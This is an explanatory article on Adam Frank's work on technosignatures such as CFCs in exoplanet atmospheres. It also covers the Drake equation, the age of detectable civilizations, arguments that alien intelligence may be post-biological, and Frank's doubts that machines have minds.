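# Adam Frank on whether alien intelligence would be artificial and whether AI ends civilizations

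## Adam Frank and the search for signs of alien technology

Adam Frank is an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester who studies how astronomers could recognize technology on planets around other stars. He also writes and talks about aliens for the general public, which has drawn him into two arguments about artificial intelligence, one over whether an old alien civilization would consist of machines and the other over whether AI tends to destroy civilizations before anyone can notice them.

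Frank holds a named chair in physics and astronomy at the University of Rochester. He began studying alien life fairly late, after years of work on how stars form. In 2024 he still described himself as relatively new to the field on a podcast from the investment firm Lux Capital, *The three revolutions in astrobiology and the search for extraterrestrial life*. His short popular guide, *The Little Book of Aliens*, came out in 2023. Lately he has also talked about AI as a separate subject. According to Dawson, Mack and Williams (2026) in *Coming up*, he was due on Rochester public radio in October 2026 to explain why he thinks most conversations about AI are misguided.

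Astronomers searching for life elsewhere look for biosignatures, which are observable signs of life of any kind. Oxygen is the usual example. In *Adam Frank on What Aliens Might Be Like*, Frank told the physicist Sean Carroll that living things keep replenishing oxygen on Earth, and that without them it would bind to rocks and disappear from the air within a million years or so. A technosignature is an observable sign of technology on or around another world, such as an industrial gas in a planet's atmosphere. Frank also uses the term "technosphere" for all of a planet's technology, considered as a layer that acts on the planet as the biosphere does.

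### Decades without money

In 2020 NASA gave a team led by Frank a grant to work out what technosignatures would look like through a telescope. Frank told Carroll that it was the agency's first grant for technosignatures in atmospheres. His university, the University of Rochester, describes it more broadly in *Are aliens real?* as the first NASA grant for any technosignatures other than radio signals. The Center for Astrophysics, in a press release that Cowing reprinted as *New Study to Search Universe for Signs of Technological Civilizations* (2020), went further and called it the first NASA grant specifically for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in over three decades. NASA was running its own search 27 years earlier, so that claim can only be true of grants in a narrow sense.

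Congress ended that search after several attempts. Senator William Proxmire gave NASA's plans a "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful spending in 1978, according to CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little*. In 1992 Representative John Duncan got the money struck from a House bill. Congressional staff blamed the "giggle factor", meaning that a politician could easily get into the papers by linking the program with little green men, as Veggeberg reported in *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*. NASA started its formal search that October anyway. Within a year Senator Richard Bryan ended it with a last-minute amendment, saying he hoped for an end to "Martian hunting season at the taxpayer's expense". The final budget deal left $1 million, which NASA could spend only on shutting the program down, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

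Frank uses the same phrase, "giggle factor", for the long funding drought that followed. Jason Wright, a Penn State astronomer who later joined Frank's team, pointed out in Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again* that no statute stopped NASA from paying for SETI. The agency had stopped inviting SETI proposals, and its 2015 astrobiology strategy excluded traditional SETI from astrobiology. Frank remembers calls for proposals that explicitly ruled it out. If caution was the main obstacle to funding, a change in attitude could remove it.

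The mood changed because astronomers discovered exoplanets, planets that orbit other stars. They found the first one around a Sun-like star in 1995 and now know of more than 5,000, so they have particular worlds to examine. In 2018 NASA held a meeting in Houston to ask for ideas about technosignatures. Speaking from the meeting in Alabama Public Radio's *NASA Hosts Conference All About Looking For Signs Of Civilization Beyond Earth* (2018), Frank repeated another researcher's estimate that if the stars were the ocean, astronomers had so far searched only a hot tub's worth.

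The grant followed two years later. Penn State's *Wright awarded NASA grant to look for signatures of alien technology* lists Wright, Jacob Haqq-Misra of the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science, Avi Loeb of Harvard and Manasvi Lingam of the Florida Institute of Technology as partners. Rochester also lists Ravi Kopparapu of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The team set out to build an online library showing which wavelengths observers should check for each kind of technology, beginning with large arrays of solar panels and industrial pollutants.

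It is unclear whether the grant is still running. Rochester has updated its page since 2020 without giving an end date or mentioning a renewal. Two 2025 papers, *Earth Detecting Earth* and *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects*, credit the grant, but scientists often thank a funder after the money has run out. The field no longer depends on this one award. NASA has also paid for a search for laser signals at Penn State, and a team at the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has catalogued more than 40 technosignature investigations, according to NASA.

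### Finding a refrigerant 40 light-years away

The pollutant work is the best example of what Frank's group does. It depends on planets whose orbits happen to take them across the face of their star as seen from Earth. The star dims a little during each crossing, or transit. The solid planet blocks most of the missing light, but some starlight passes through the thin ring of atmosphere around the planet's edge and reaches the telescope. Each gas in that ring absorbs particular wavelengths, so the planet blocks slightly more light and looks slightly bigger at those wavelengths. Astronomers split the starlight into its colors, measure the dimming at each one, and compare the pattern with chemists' laboratory measurements.

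Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are promising gases to look for. Industry made them as refrigerants and cleaning agents until most countries banned the ones that destroy ozone. The two most common, CFC-11 and CFC-12, have no known natural source on Earth, and they absorb infrared light strongly. CFC-11 lasts about 55 years in Earth's air and CFC-12 about 140, so the gases would remain for decades after production stopped.

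In *Detectability of Chlorofluorocarbons in the Atmospheres of Habitable M-dwarf Planets*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues (2022) calculated whether the James Webb Space Telescope could detect chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Frank is the fourth of the six authors. Their main target was TRAPPIST-1e, a rocky planet a little smaller than Earth and about 40 light-years away. It circles a small red star every 6.1 days. They ran a climate model of the planet as an ocean world with a nitrogen atmosphere and four levels of CFCs: none, today's level on Earth (0.225 parts per billion of CFC-11 and 0.515 of CFC-12), twice that, and five times that. From each run they computed the spectrum that Webb would record. They then subtracted the CFC-free spectrum and divided the difference by the expected noise.

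At Earth's present level, the signal was about three times the noise after roughly 100 hours of observing, which the team describes as a hint worth following up rather than a firm detection. At double the level it was about five times the noise, and at five times the level about ten. The team assumes here that combining many observations can reduce the instrument's error to 10 millionths of the star's light. If the error stays at 50 millionths, which the team considers very conservative, Webb could not detect even five times Earth's level, however long it observed.

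The 100 hours are also harder to get than they sound, because only time in transit counts. TRAPPIST-1e offers Webb about 100 usable transits in six years, each lasting around an hour, so the telescope would have to observe nearly all of them. Overheads would double or triple the telescope time. Frank spoke more loosely when he told Carroll that Webb could find CFCs at Earth's level in a few hundred hours, "with a couple of assumptions", and "certainly" at five or ten times that level. Even at those higher levels, detection is certain only if the noise turns out to be low.

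The dip in the light would not necessarily prove that a planet has technology. Methane, ammonia and several other gases absorb in the same part of the infrared, and the team did not test whether an observer could distinguish them from CFCs in a real spectrum. They also held the CFC level fixed, with no chemistry to make or destroy the gas. Frank likes to repeat the physicist Sara Walker's line that a molecule is not a technosignature. An observer would need to know the planet's temperature, its pressure and what else is in its atmosphere before concluding that technology produced the gas.

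TRAPPIST-1 is also an unusually favorable case. The star is barely larger than Jupiter, so a planet's ring of air covers a fair share of its disc. The Sun's disc is about 70 times larger in area, and a Webb telescope at TRAPPIST-1 could not detect the CFCs around Earth. Aliens also might not leave such gases in their air, given that humans noticed the damage and mostly stopped emitting them. Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that a civilization might be too disorganized to stop, might not care, or might be warming its planet on purpose. Several of the same researchers explored deliberate warming in *Artificial Greenhouse Gases as Exoplanet Technosignatures* (Schwieterman, Fauchez and colleagues, 2024). Some of the paper's simulated atmospheres hold 100 parts per million of such gases, over a hundred thousand times Earth's level of the two CFCs.

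For comparison, the CFC team cites estimates that Webb would need about 600 hours to find ozone, and about 800 to find oxygen, both ordinary biosignatures, on a TRAPPIST-1e with Earth's air. Searching for signs of industry as well would take little extra telescope time, because the same observations serve for both.

### No message required

When the astronomer Frank Drake began SETI in 1960, he pointed a radio telescope at Sun-like stars and hoped for a signal. Adam Frank objects that this kind of search more or less needs a beacon, because a transmitter that broadcast in every direction would have to be extremely bright for anyone to detect it at such distances. The senders would have to want contact and guess how we would listen. Frank has said that this chain of "they know that we know" is one reason he stayed out of SETI. He compares astronomers to detectives on a stakeout, and prefers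 to look for what he calls metabolic technosignatures, the by-products of a civilization's ordinary activity.

This contrast is slightly overstated, because sensitive radio telescopes could also pick up leakage that nobody meant to send. The full Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio observatory, might detect radar like ours from a few of the nearest stars. Vishal Gajjar of the SETI Institute, interviewed in BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *I'm very optimistic there's life out there* (2026), looks for signals as narrow as a single tone, which no known natural process produces. Such a tone would be much harder to explain away than a sign of pollution, such as a dip in the infrared that might be methane.

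Frank's other argument for the stakeout comes from thermodynamics and is more general than any argument about refrigerants. He says we have no idea what a civilization looks like, except that it uses energy to do work. Doing work produces waste heat, which has to go somewhere. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that a very ambitious civilization might surround its star with solar collectors, which would warm up and glow in the infrared. A solid "Dyson sphere" would be unstable, so people now imagine a swarm of orbiting machines.

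Carroll didn't think anyone would see the glow. He said a clever civilization would run a second machine on the first one's waste heat, a third on the second's, and so on until the remaining heat was barely warmer than empty space, which is about three degrees above absolute zero. Frank replied that some of the energy would always escape as heat. Reusing energy doesn't destroy it, so in the long run a swarm must radiate as much power as it takes in, but a bigger swarm can do so at a lower temperature. Each square meter of a surface radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so to radiate the same total power, a shell's width must grow as the inverse square of its temperature. A shell around the Sun at Earth's distance would be at about 390 kelvin. One that radiated the same power at 10 kelvin would have to be about 1,500 times wider. Carroll's civilization could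 therefore hide from an infrared survey, but only by building an enormous shell.

Frank would rather observe planets than look for galaxy-scale engineering. Engineering a galaxy would require a degree of coordination that he isn't sure is possible, but humans have already shown that a species can change a planet.

This kind of search is relevant to the question of machine aliens because it assumes so little. Frank told Lux Capital's hosts that astronomers are looking for technology, "not intelligence", and that they are not going to find a poem. He was arguing against 1960s ideas of what a civilization must be like. One can readily infer from his definition that the search would work equally well on machines, because a computer gets hot whether or not anything alive is using it. CFCs are a less neutral test than heat, because a society of machines might have no reason to live on a mild, wet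 planet or to put refrigerants in its air. Detecting either would reveal the technology but not who or what was running it.

### Three ideas about how many there are

Drake also left the field its best-known formula. The Drake equation is a product of seven factors that gives N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

- R is the number of suitable stars that form in the galaxy each year.
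- f_p is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- n_e is the number of planets per such system that could support life.
- f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life begins.
- f_i is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves.
- f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology detectable from afar.
- L is how long, in years, a civilization stays detectable.

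Astronomers now have decent figures for the first two factors and a rough one for the third. The rest are guesses, and L may be the least certain. Suppose the first six multiply to one new detectable civilization per century. The galaxy would then hold two at a time if each lasts 200 years, or 10,000 if each lasts a million years. Long-lived civilizations are also the easiest to detect, so any we find will probably be older than ours.

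Frank and the astronomer Woody Sullivan used the equation without L to ask whether any other civilization has ever existed, however briefly. The observable universe has had about 10^22 planets at the right distance from their stars for liquid water, Frank told Lex Fridman in *Adam Frank*, so humans are likely to be the first only if the chance of a civilization per planet is below about one in 10^22. He calls this threshold the "pessimism line". At a chance of one in 10^20, which he describes as about the gloomiest serious estimate, there would have been around a hundred civilizations. Carroll responded that nobody has a principled way to estimate the chance that life starts at all, and Frank largely agreed. The result gives no reason to think that the actual chance is above the threshold, and it doesn't address whether any other civilization exists now.

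The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that aliens should have had time to reach Earth, yet we see none. It goes back to a 1950 remark by the physicist Enrico Fermi. According to Frank, Michael Hart calculated in 1975 that a species traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread across the galaxy in about 600,000 years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years. Frank's own answer is that settlements die out and leave parts of the galaxy empty for long periods.

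Another answer is that very few civilizations ever set out into space. The economist Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever step stops most dead matter from becoming a civilization that spreads through space. The step could be in our past if, for example, the origin of life was a very unlikely event. It could also be ahead of us if something ends technological species soon after they appear, in which case L is short.

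## The case for machine aliens and Frank's objections

The usual argument for machine aliens starts from the idea that an old civilization has had time to become something other than flesh and blood, so it matters whether the aliens we might detect are old. In *Contact Inequality*, Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) asked how long a civilization has probably existed by the time another one notices it. (David Kipping and Caleb Scharf were both astronomers at Columbia University.) They counted any intelligence that produces technosignatures and gave artificial intelligence as an example, so their result covers machines without assuming that there are any.

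### Old trees in the forest

They started with a simple guess about lifetimes. Suppose a civilization runs the same risk of ending in every year of its existence, however long it has already lasted. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution, as they do for radioactive atoms. If τ is the mean lifetime, the probability density of a lifetime L is

p(L) = (1/τ) e^(−L/τ)

Under this rule, most civilizations die fairly young and a few last many times the mean. Kipping and colleagues note that the rule roughly fits how long biological families last in the fossil record, though they don't insist that it is true. It also fits the lifetimes of past human civilizations, which have a mean of 336 years.

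A civilization that lasts ten times as long gives others ten times as many chances to notice it. They therefore multiplied the distribution by L, which after rescaling gives

p(L | detected) = (L/τ²) e^(−L/τ)

The mean lifetime of a detected civilization is then 2τ instead of τ. We would detect it at a random point in its life, so its average age at detection is τ, twice the average age we would get by picking at random from every civilization that ever exists.

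Kipping and colleagues compare this to an old forest. Trees over 1,000 years old might be only 1% of all the trees that ever grow there, but 10% of those standing at any one time, because they stand for so long.

The effect is extreme when lifetimes differ a lot. Suppose half of all civilizations last 200 years and half last a million. The number alive at any moment is the rate at which they arise times how long they last, so there would be 1,000,000 long-lived civilizations for every 200 short-lived ones. The long-lived kind would make up about 99.98% of those alive. Even if only one civilization in a thousand were long-lived, that kind would make up about 83%.

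Judging whether a detected civilization is older than ours also requires an estimate of τ, the mean lifetime, and the only evidence is that humans have been detectable for some period A and still are. Kipping and colleagues combined this fact with a starting assumption chosen to be as uninformative as possible, and got a probability for τ proportional to τ^(−1/2) e^(−A/τ), up to some ceiling. If the ceiling is more than about 2.7 times A, a detected civilization is more likely to be older than ours than younger. If A is 100 years, this requires only that the mean lifetime could be more than about 270 years. By the same formula, the chance that the other civilization is older is about 75% with a ceiling of ten times A, and about 98% with a ceiling of a thousand times A.

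When the ceiling is high, the expected value of τ is about a third of whatever ceiling one picked, so we can't use the calculation to determine whether neighboring civilizations are a thousand years older than ours or a billion. The forest effect is much more secure, because it holds for any mean lifetime.

The argument assumes that old civilizations are about as easy to detect as young ones, but old ones might hide or become so efficient that they blend into nature. Kipping and colleagues reply that the conclusion would reverse only if detectability fell so steeply with age that longer-lived civilizations had fewer chances of being detected over their whole lives. They doubt this because hiding would probably take deliberate effort and a lot of resources.

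Kipping (2025) raises another complication in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, arguing that the first civilization we detect will probably be unusually "loud", and perhaps dying. Supernovae, for example, occur only about twice per century in a galaxy like ours, but they are so bright that astronomers find thousands every year. If civilizations are loud for a millionth of the time, loud ones will make up most detections once they are more than 10,000 times brighter than quiet ones. A source that much brighter is visible from 100 times as far away, and so within a million times the volume. Kipping suggests that the brightest event humans could produce is a global nuclear war. The first civilization we find could therefore be a young one destroying itself, even if most living civilizations are ancient.

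### From old to artificial

The British cosmologist Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio add the step from old civilizations to machine intelligence in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They expect a search to find post-biological intelligence, meaning intelligence that began with living creatures but now runs on machines.

Their main reason is that the biological phase looks short. Human technological civilization is a few thousand years old at most, and they think machines may overtake us within another century or two. Those machines could last for billions of years and improve much faster than natural selection allows. All this might have happened a billion years ago around a star older than the Sun. They also argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of a brain made of cells, that humans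 may already be close to the limit, and that computers face no such limits. The last claim is too strong, since computers have to get rid of heat and can't send signals faster than light, but the argument only depends on their limits being much higher than ours.

Life needs a planet's surface to get started, but electronic intelligence doesn't need liquid water or air, and Rees and Livio suggest that it might even prefer zero gravity for building very large things. Rees had applied similar reasoning to human spaceflight in Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*, writing that every advance in AI and miniaturization weakens the practical case for sending people into space. The same would presumably be true for any species that has to carry its own air into space.

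The philosopher Susan Schneider also thinks the greatest intelligences in the universe may be post-biological, and says Rees and Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, share this view. Schneider argues that the move from biological to synthetic intelligence may be a general pattern across the cosmos, and one that takes just a few hundred years. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien*, Schneider warns that an alien AI could be far more durable than biological life.

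How long civilizations last matters more to the argument than how quickly they become machines. Suppose every civilization spends 300 years as a biological species with technology and then a million years as machines. We would find it in its biological phase about 0.03% of the time. Now suppose that only one civilization in ten makes the switch, and that the other nine survive just as long as biological species. Nine in ten of the civilizations alive would then be biological, and all of them might be very old. So for most aliens to be machines, either nearly every civilization has to switch or the machines have to last much longer than the species that don't.

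Frank co-wrote a paper that helps with the second of these. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, compare how many places in the galaxy should show signs of technology with how many should show signs of life. Frank is the third of the six authors. They write two versions of the Drake equation and divide one by the other, which leaves

N(tech)/N(bio) = f_t × L_t/L_b

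Here f_t is the fraction of living planets that produce detectable technology, L_t is how long the technology stays detectable, and L_b is how long the biosphere stays detectable. Going by Earth's past, the ratio should be tiny, because life has been here for about four billion years and detectable technology for somewhere between decades and millennia.

Wright and colleagues think this reasoning wrongly ties technology to the biosphere that produced it. Earth will probably stay habitable for only about another billion years, but machines could keep running here afterwards, as they already do on Mars. Solar collectors on an airless moon might stay visible for hundreds of millions of years, and with automation and AI some technology could keep working long after its makers were gone. Technology can also spread to other planets. By their count, the solar system has one planet with an obvious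 biosphere and four with technology on or around them, because human probes were transmitting from Venus, Mars and Jupiter. Machines that copy themselves could spread between stars with nothing living aboard, and a robot ship is easier to build than one that has to keep a crew alive. In the most extreme case, sites of technology might outnumber sites of life by ten billion to one.

The authors argue only that it is possible for technology to outlast and outspread life. They see "no incontrovertible reason" why it couldn't, but they give no odds. Much of the technology they describe wouldn't be intelligent either. A field of dead solar panels would be a technosignature even if no intelligence, biological or artificial, remained there. Still, anyone who accepts the paper's argument accepts that technology doesn't need biology to keep it going, which is a large part of what Rees and Schneider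 need to show.

### Four doubts in a little book

In *The Little Book of Aliens*, Frank asks what follows if most aliens aren't "gooey". Robin Hanson, who named the Great Filter, quoted a shortened version of the passage in a review on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Frank presents the case for machine aliens fairly. He writes that some species might decide not to move into computers, but those that did would be far smarter and stronger, so evolution would eventually weed out the others "on galactic or cosmic scales". If that is right, it doesn't matter much how many species switch at first.

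It isn't obvious that the selection would happen, though, because weeding out requires some kind of competition, and Rees and Livio deny that machines would have to compete. They say that natural selection would no longer shape the machines, which might lead "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years. They need this claim to explain why the machines haven't turned up here. But a contemplative machine is no threat to a biological species around another star, so it is hard to make both arguments at once.

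Frank doesn't make this objection. He offers four others, all aimed at the idea that the rise of "robot overlords" is inevitable.

Frank says it isn't clear that AI will ever reach anything like general intelligence. If it can't, the machine civilizations Rees describes don't exist, and of the four doubts this one would weaken his case the most. For the objection to succeed, though, general AI would have to be out of reach for every species everywhere, however long they worked on it. Delays don't help Frank much. According to The Daily Beast's *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought in 1970 that a computer with human intelligence was three to eight years away, and he was badly wrong. But if a species takes 10,000 years to build general AI and its machines then last a million, the biological phase is still only about 1% of the total. AI's progress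 since the book came out has also made it harder to argue that general AI is impossible.

Frank also doubts that anyone can copy a mind into a computer, which he calls downloading and most people call uploading. In Planetary Radio's *Book Club Edition* (2026), he said that we don't understand consciousness well enough to think we could move it, and that living things are not "machines made out of meat". If he is right, no alien ever becomes a machine, but aliens can still build machines that outlive them. Rees and Livio's argument works just as well with such successors as with copies, so the impossibility of uploading does little to change what astronomers should expect to find. If uploading is merely very difficult, some species could succeed where others fail, and the selection argument would then count against the species that failed.

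Frank's suggestion that machines might "go back to biology again after a few billion years" supports the case for machine aliens. The galaxy is a little over ten billion years old, so a civilization that spent a few billion years as machines before returning to biology would probably still be machines when we looked. His objection works only if civilizations return to biology soon after becoming machines and then stay biological.

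The last of the four possibilities, that biology is better at certain things, seems the best. It weakens the selection argument directly, since a species that is better at something may survive alongside a rival that is better at most things, and it doesn't require anything to be impossible. Plausible examples are that living cells repair and copy themselves out of common materials and that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Rees conceded in Nautilus that the Curiosity rover might miss discoveries on Mars that no human geologist could overlook, although he expects that advantage to shrink.

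However, anyone able to build superhuman machines could presumably also engineer living tissue, so the likely result would be a mixture, with each used where it worked best. Elsewhere in the book, Frank imagines something similar, a ten-million-year-old civilization that has turned itself into a planet-wide forest in which every tree is a sentient biological supercomputer. It is hard to say which side of the argument this example supports.

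Frank's four doubts are all about what may be true. That is enough to show that machine aliens aren't inevitable, as he set out to do. Rees and Livio could accept all four possibilities and still think machines more likely than not.

### Looking at planets anyway

Frank was more open to the idea of machine aliens when he talked to Carroll in December 2023. He doubts that a civilization could coordinate across a galaxy, because the speed of light may make it very hard to hold together unless its members live for a very long time. Carroll asked why such an advanced species wouldn't have conquered death. Frank wasn't sure that it could, but he said that beings who were "fully silicon" might get around the problem, and that how long the biological era lasts was a real question. He then returned to his preference for planets, where Earth is at least one proven case.

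This is a good reason to look at planets first, but it doesn't make them the most likely place for aliens. Frank's own work on age makes the choice harder to defend. In *Contact Inequality*, Kipping and colleagues conclude that pollution and climate change are less likely to reveal a much older civilization, because neither is sustainable for long. They add that such a civilization may have left its home world or spread beyond it. Rees and Livio go further, saying that the aliens won't have stayed on the surface.

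Frank has answers to this. On Planetary Radio, he raised deliberate warming with chlorofluorocarbons, which a civilization could continue for as long as it liked. He also suggested that a species might cover a world like Mercury with solar panels and beam the power home, and that the panels would still glint after the species had died. Such panels would also suit machines.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson complains that Frank keeps imagining aliens much like us, in short-lived communities near the surface of some planet. He cites a passage in which Frank writes that if it takes 200 years to send a diplomat to another planet and nobody lives past 100, there will be no galactic empires, only separate planetary cultures. That conclusion follows only for creatures with human lifespans, and in the same book Frank takes seriously the idea that aliens might be machines. Hanson wants more attention to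 civilizations that have been expanding for millions of years, which would be visible from very far away under his own model.

Hanson also says that Frank admits aliens should be much older than us but draws no implications from it. That isn't quite fair, because Frank drew an encouraging one on Stuff to Blow Your Mind's *The Search For Alien Life, with Astrophysicist Adam Frank* (2023). He said that any civilization we find will probably be older than ours, so finding one would prove that a species can survive its own technology for a long time. But that is a lesson for humans, and Frank writes that when we try to describe the older civilization itself, it can feel "almost impossible" to say anything that isn't just a story.

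The best reply to Hanson is that Earth is the only case we know. Frank likes to tell a story about a SETI meeting in the 1970s where physicists were explaining what advanced civilizations would do. The only historian in the room stood up and said that no civilization in history had ever done anything like that, and the physicists ignored the remark. Frank thinks they had all been reading the same science fiction. Hanson also relies on Earth, since he is confident that aliens will go on using human innovations such as math, law and computers. Rees, Livio and Schneider rely on it too when they estimate how long the biological phase lasts. But biology has produced technology only once on Earth, and no machine civilization has yet replaced its makers, so their estimates extrapolate from a handover that hasn't happened.

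One case is weak evidence either way, however. Wright and colleagues, including Frank, warn that humanity may be a poor guide to how long alien technology lasts, and it is not obviously a better guide to whether aliens stay biological. Frank no longer seems to rely heavily on the human example. When Planetary Radio's Mat Kaplan asked him in December 2025 whether machine life would change the search, he repeated his doubts about uploading but said that, even if he was right, there was "a strong possibility" that what we detect will be machines. He said that would be fine, since somebody must have built them.

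## Whether a machine could have a mind

If the first aliens we detect are machines, they may or may not have minds. In a passage of *The Little Book of Aliens* that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Frank imagines a species whose machines rapidly outpace it. The machines are highly intelligent but never self-aware, and they get so good at reproducing and finding energy that they spread through the universe, consuming one star system after another. Frank writes that we could never talk to them because there "wouldn't be anyone in there to talk to".

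In this story, Frank's machines can do almost anything but have no awareness. Chatbots show that machines can hold a conversation, so the star-eaters might be perfectly good at it. Frank presumably means that we wouldn't be talking to a being that experiences anything.

Frank accepts that a system can be clever in some sense without being conscious. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Adam Frank*, from December 2024, he describes a paper on planetary intelligence that he wrote with physicist Sara Walker and astrobiologist David Grinspoon. Living things can respond to a rise in the planet's temperature in ways that bring it back down, so the biosphere in some sense "knows" what is happening. Frank calls this cognitive activity but says it isn't conscious.

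### Sixty degrees and feeling cold

Frank's reasons for doubting that minds are computers come mostly from *The Blind Spot*, a 2024 book he wrote with the theoretical physicist Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson. The eye has a small blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, but nobody could see without that nerve. The three authors think experience has a similar place in science. Nobody could do science without already being someone who sees, feels and talks to other people, yet scientists usually leave this experience out of their picture of the world.

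Frank's main example is temperature. People began with feelings of hot and cold, which are private. They then noticed that mercury in a marked tube rises in hot things and falls in cold ones, which gave them something they could agree on. From those readings, scientists eventually built thermodynamics. Frank accepts all of this, but he says it is a mistake to forget where the numbers came from and think that 60 degrees is more real than feeling cold. The philosopher Edmund Husserl called this kind of mistake "surreptitious substitution".

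Frank thinks people who treat the mind as a computer are also substituting abstractions for experience. Scientists formed those abstractions by setting experience aside, because only then did they have something they could measure. He doesn't see how anyone could then "jam experience back in" by building a model out of those abstractions. When Fridman asked whether experience might be an illusion, Frank answered, "An illusion looking from where?" He thinks the question assumes a viewpoint outside all experience, which nobody has.

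Frank rejects both the claim that everything is physical and the opposite extreme, that everything is mind, because each describes the world from an imaginary outside viewpoint. He admits that he and his co-authors have no replacement theory, and leaves that to "the next science to come".

The argument is good against anyone who thinks a computational model would explain experience, but much weaker as an argument that machines have no experience. A description of a human brain in terms of cells and voltages also leaves experience out, yet brains have it. So if a computational description of a machine leaves experience out, that is little evidence that the machine lacks it. To distinguish brains from machines, Frank needs a difference between the things themselves, and he looks for it in biology.

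### The cell and its membrane

The difference he relies on is autopoiesis, a system's ability to produce and maintain itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the 1970s. Frank's standard example is the membrane around a cell. The membrane keeps the cell alive by letting some molecules in and keeping others out, and only a living cell can make the membrane. A car, by contrast, contributes nothing to the factory that makes cars.

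The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen tried to make this idea exact. A cell's metabolism uses enzymes to turn food into the materials the cell needs. The enzymes wear out, so a repair process replaces them, and that process needs renewing too. A machine can be traced back through a chain of builders to a human. Rosen argued that in an organism the chain closes on itself, because the products of metabolism also renew the repair process. He called this "closure to efficient cause", where an efficient cause is whatever makes a thing. He also claimed to have proved that no computer simulation could fully capture such a system. Frank said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people still argue about whether the proof is valid.

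Frank is also part of a project on "semantic information", which in its simplest form counts only the information that helps an organism stay alive. By Claude Shannon's standard measure, a message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit whether or not the result matters to anyone. Suppose a bacterium can sense which of two directions has more sugar and which of two harmless colors the light is, and that all four combinations are equally likely. It receives two bits by Shannon's measure, but only the bit about sugar affects whether it eats. A phone handles far more bits than a bacterium, but none of them help it stay alive. This distinction is presumably what Frank has in mind when he describes life as the only system that uses information.

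A civilization of scaled-up versions of today's computers would fail all these tests. It might keep a planet's power grid running for a billion years, but no part of it would need the power the way a cell needs sugar, and nothing in it would have a mind.

### A machine that builds itself

It is less clear what Frank should say about a machine that repairs and copies itself. A Mars rover that could swap its own wheels wouldn't count as autopoietic, since somebody else made the spare wheels. But suppose a probe mines an asteroid, makes its own metal and chips, and rebuilds the equipment it makes them with. It would then produce and maintain itself much as a cell does. It would also have to read its sensors correctly or run out of power, so the readings would carry semantic information for it. Life may be the only system we know of that uses information in this sense, but that doesn't rule out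 such a probe.

Frank objects to this in a May 2024 essay quoted in Mind Matters' *Will a Machine Ever Behave Like a Life Form?* (2024). He argues that a self-repairing machine would still be following a plan its human designer thought up. That is true of the first probe, but no bacterium came up with its own plan either; it got its genes from its parent. A bacterium that chemists assembled atom by atom from a blueprint would be following somebody else's plan, and it would be just as alive as any other bacterium.

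The plan could also change. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a machine can copy itself if it carries a description of itself and uses it twice, first as instructions for building the copy and then as a text to duplicate. Cells use DNA in both ways. If the copying occasionally went wrong and the better copies spread, then after a million years very little of the plan might come from whoever wrote the first version. Walker, Frank's co-author on planetary intelligence, writes in Noema's *AI Is Life* that cells and computers both require evolution and selection along a lineage, and she doesn't sharply distinguish them in this respect.

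Even if Rosen's proof is valid, it doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns simulations. A probe that mines real metal and makes parts from it isn't a simulation.

Frank applies autopoiesis to whole planets, which also favors long-lived machines. He told Fridman that humanity's technosphere is "immature", because we are damaging the conditions it depends on, and that for now "we're not autopoietic". A machine civilization that had kept itself going for ten million years would have solved this problem, so by his standard it would be closer to being alive than our technosphere is.

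A machine might have feelings, if Frank is right about where they come from. His early 2026 essay *Why organisms are more than machines* sets out the ideas of Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who argued in 1966 that a living thing is a pattern that must keep renewing itself or die. A rock stays a rock without doing anything, but an organism has to keep replacing its atoms to go on existing. Jonas thought that this precarious existence gives every organism a purpose, and that even bacteria have some feeling of being alive. Frank goes further and writes that the loop of self-maintaining activity, in a sense, "is experience".

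If so, a machine that closed the same loop would have at least as strong a claim to experience as a bacterium. Frank doesn't draw this conclusion in the essay, but it complicates his account of star-eating machines, which he describes as "essentially alive". They might still lack *self*-awareness, as bacteria presumably do, but they would then have some experience.

Bacterial spores can lie dormant for years, so being able to switch a machine off for a century and restart it may not mean that it has less at stake. When Fridman asked directly whether machines could have agency, Frank gave a much more moderate answer than the title of the Jonas essay suggests. He said he wouldn't rule out machine agency and saw no reason why the "strange loop" of life couldn't happen in silicon, though he thought a machine's experience might be very different from ours.

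### From NBC to Rochester radio

Frank's public statements about AI go back to at least September 5, 2018, the date his website gives for his NBC essay *AI Might Not Kill Us, But It Will Make Us Excruciatingly Boring*. Low (2019) reprints part of the essay in *AI Might Not Kill Humans*. Frank attacks the "computational theory of mind", the view that a person is software running on the brain's "gooey neural hardware". He writes of a world of "unconscious machines" and worries that they will constrain people and make them less human.

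WXXI News' *Astrophysicist Adam Frank on the nature of intelligence* (March 2023) quotes Frank as writing that early AI researchers hoped to build machines that thought like people, but "That is not what happened." This claim is fairly safe, and it doesn't imply any limit on how capable the machines might become. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in August 2026 on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, saying that AI systems learn and reason very differently from humans.

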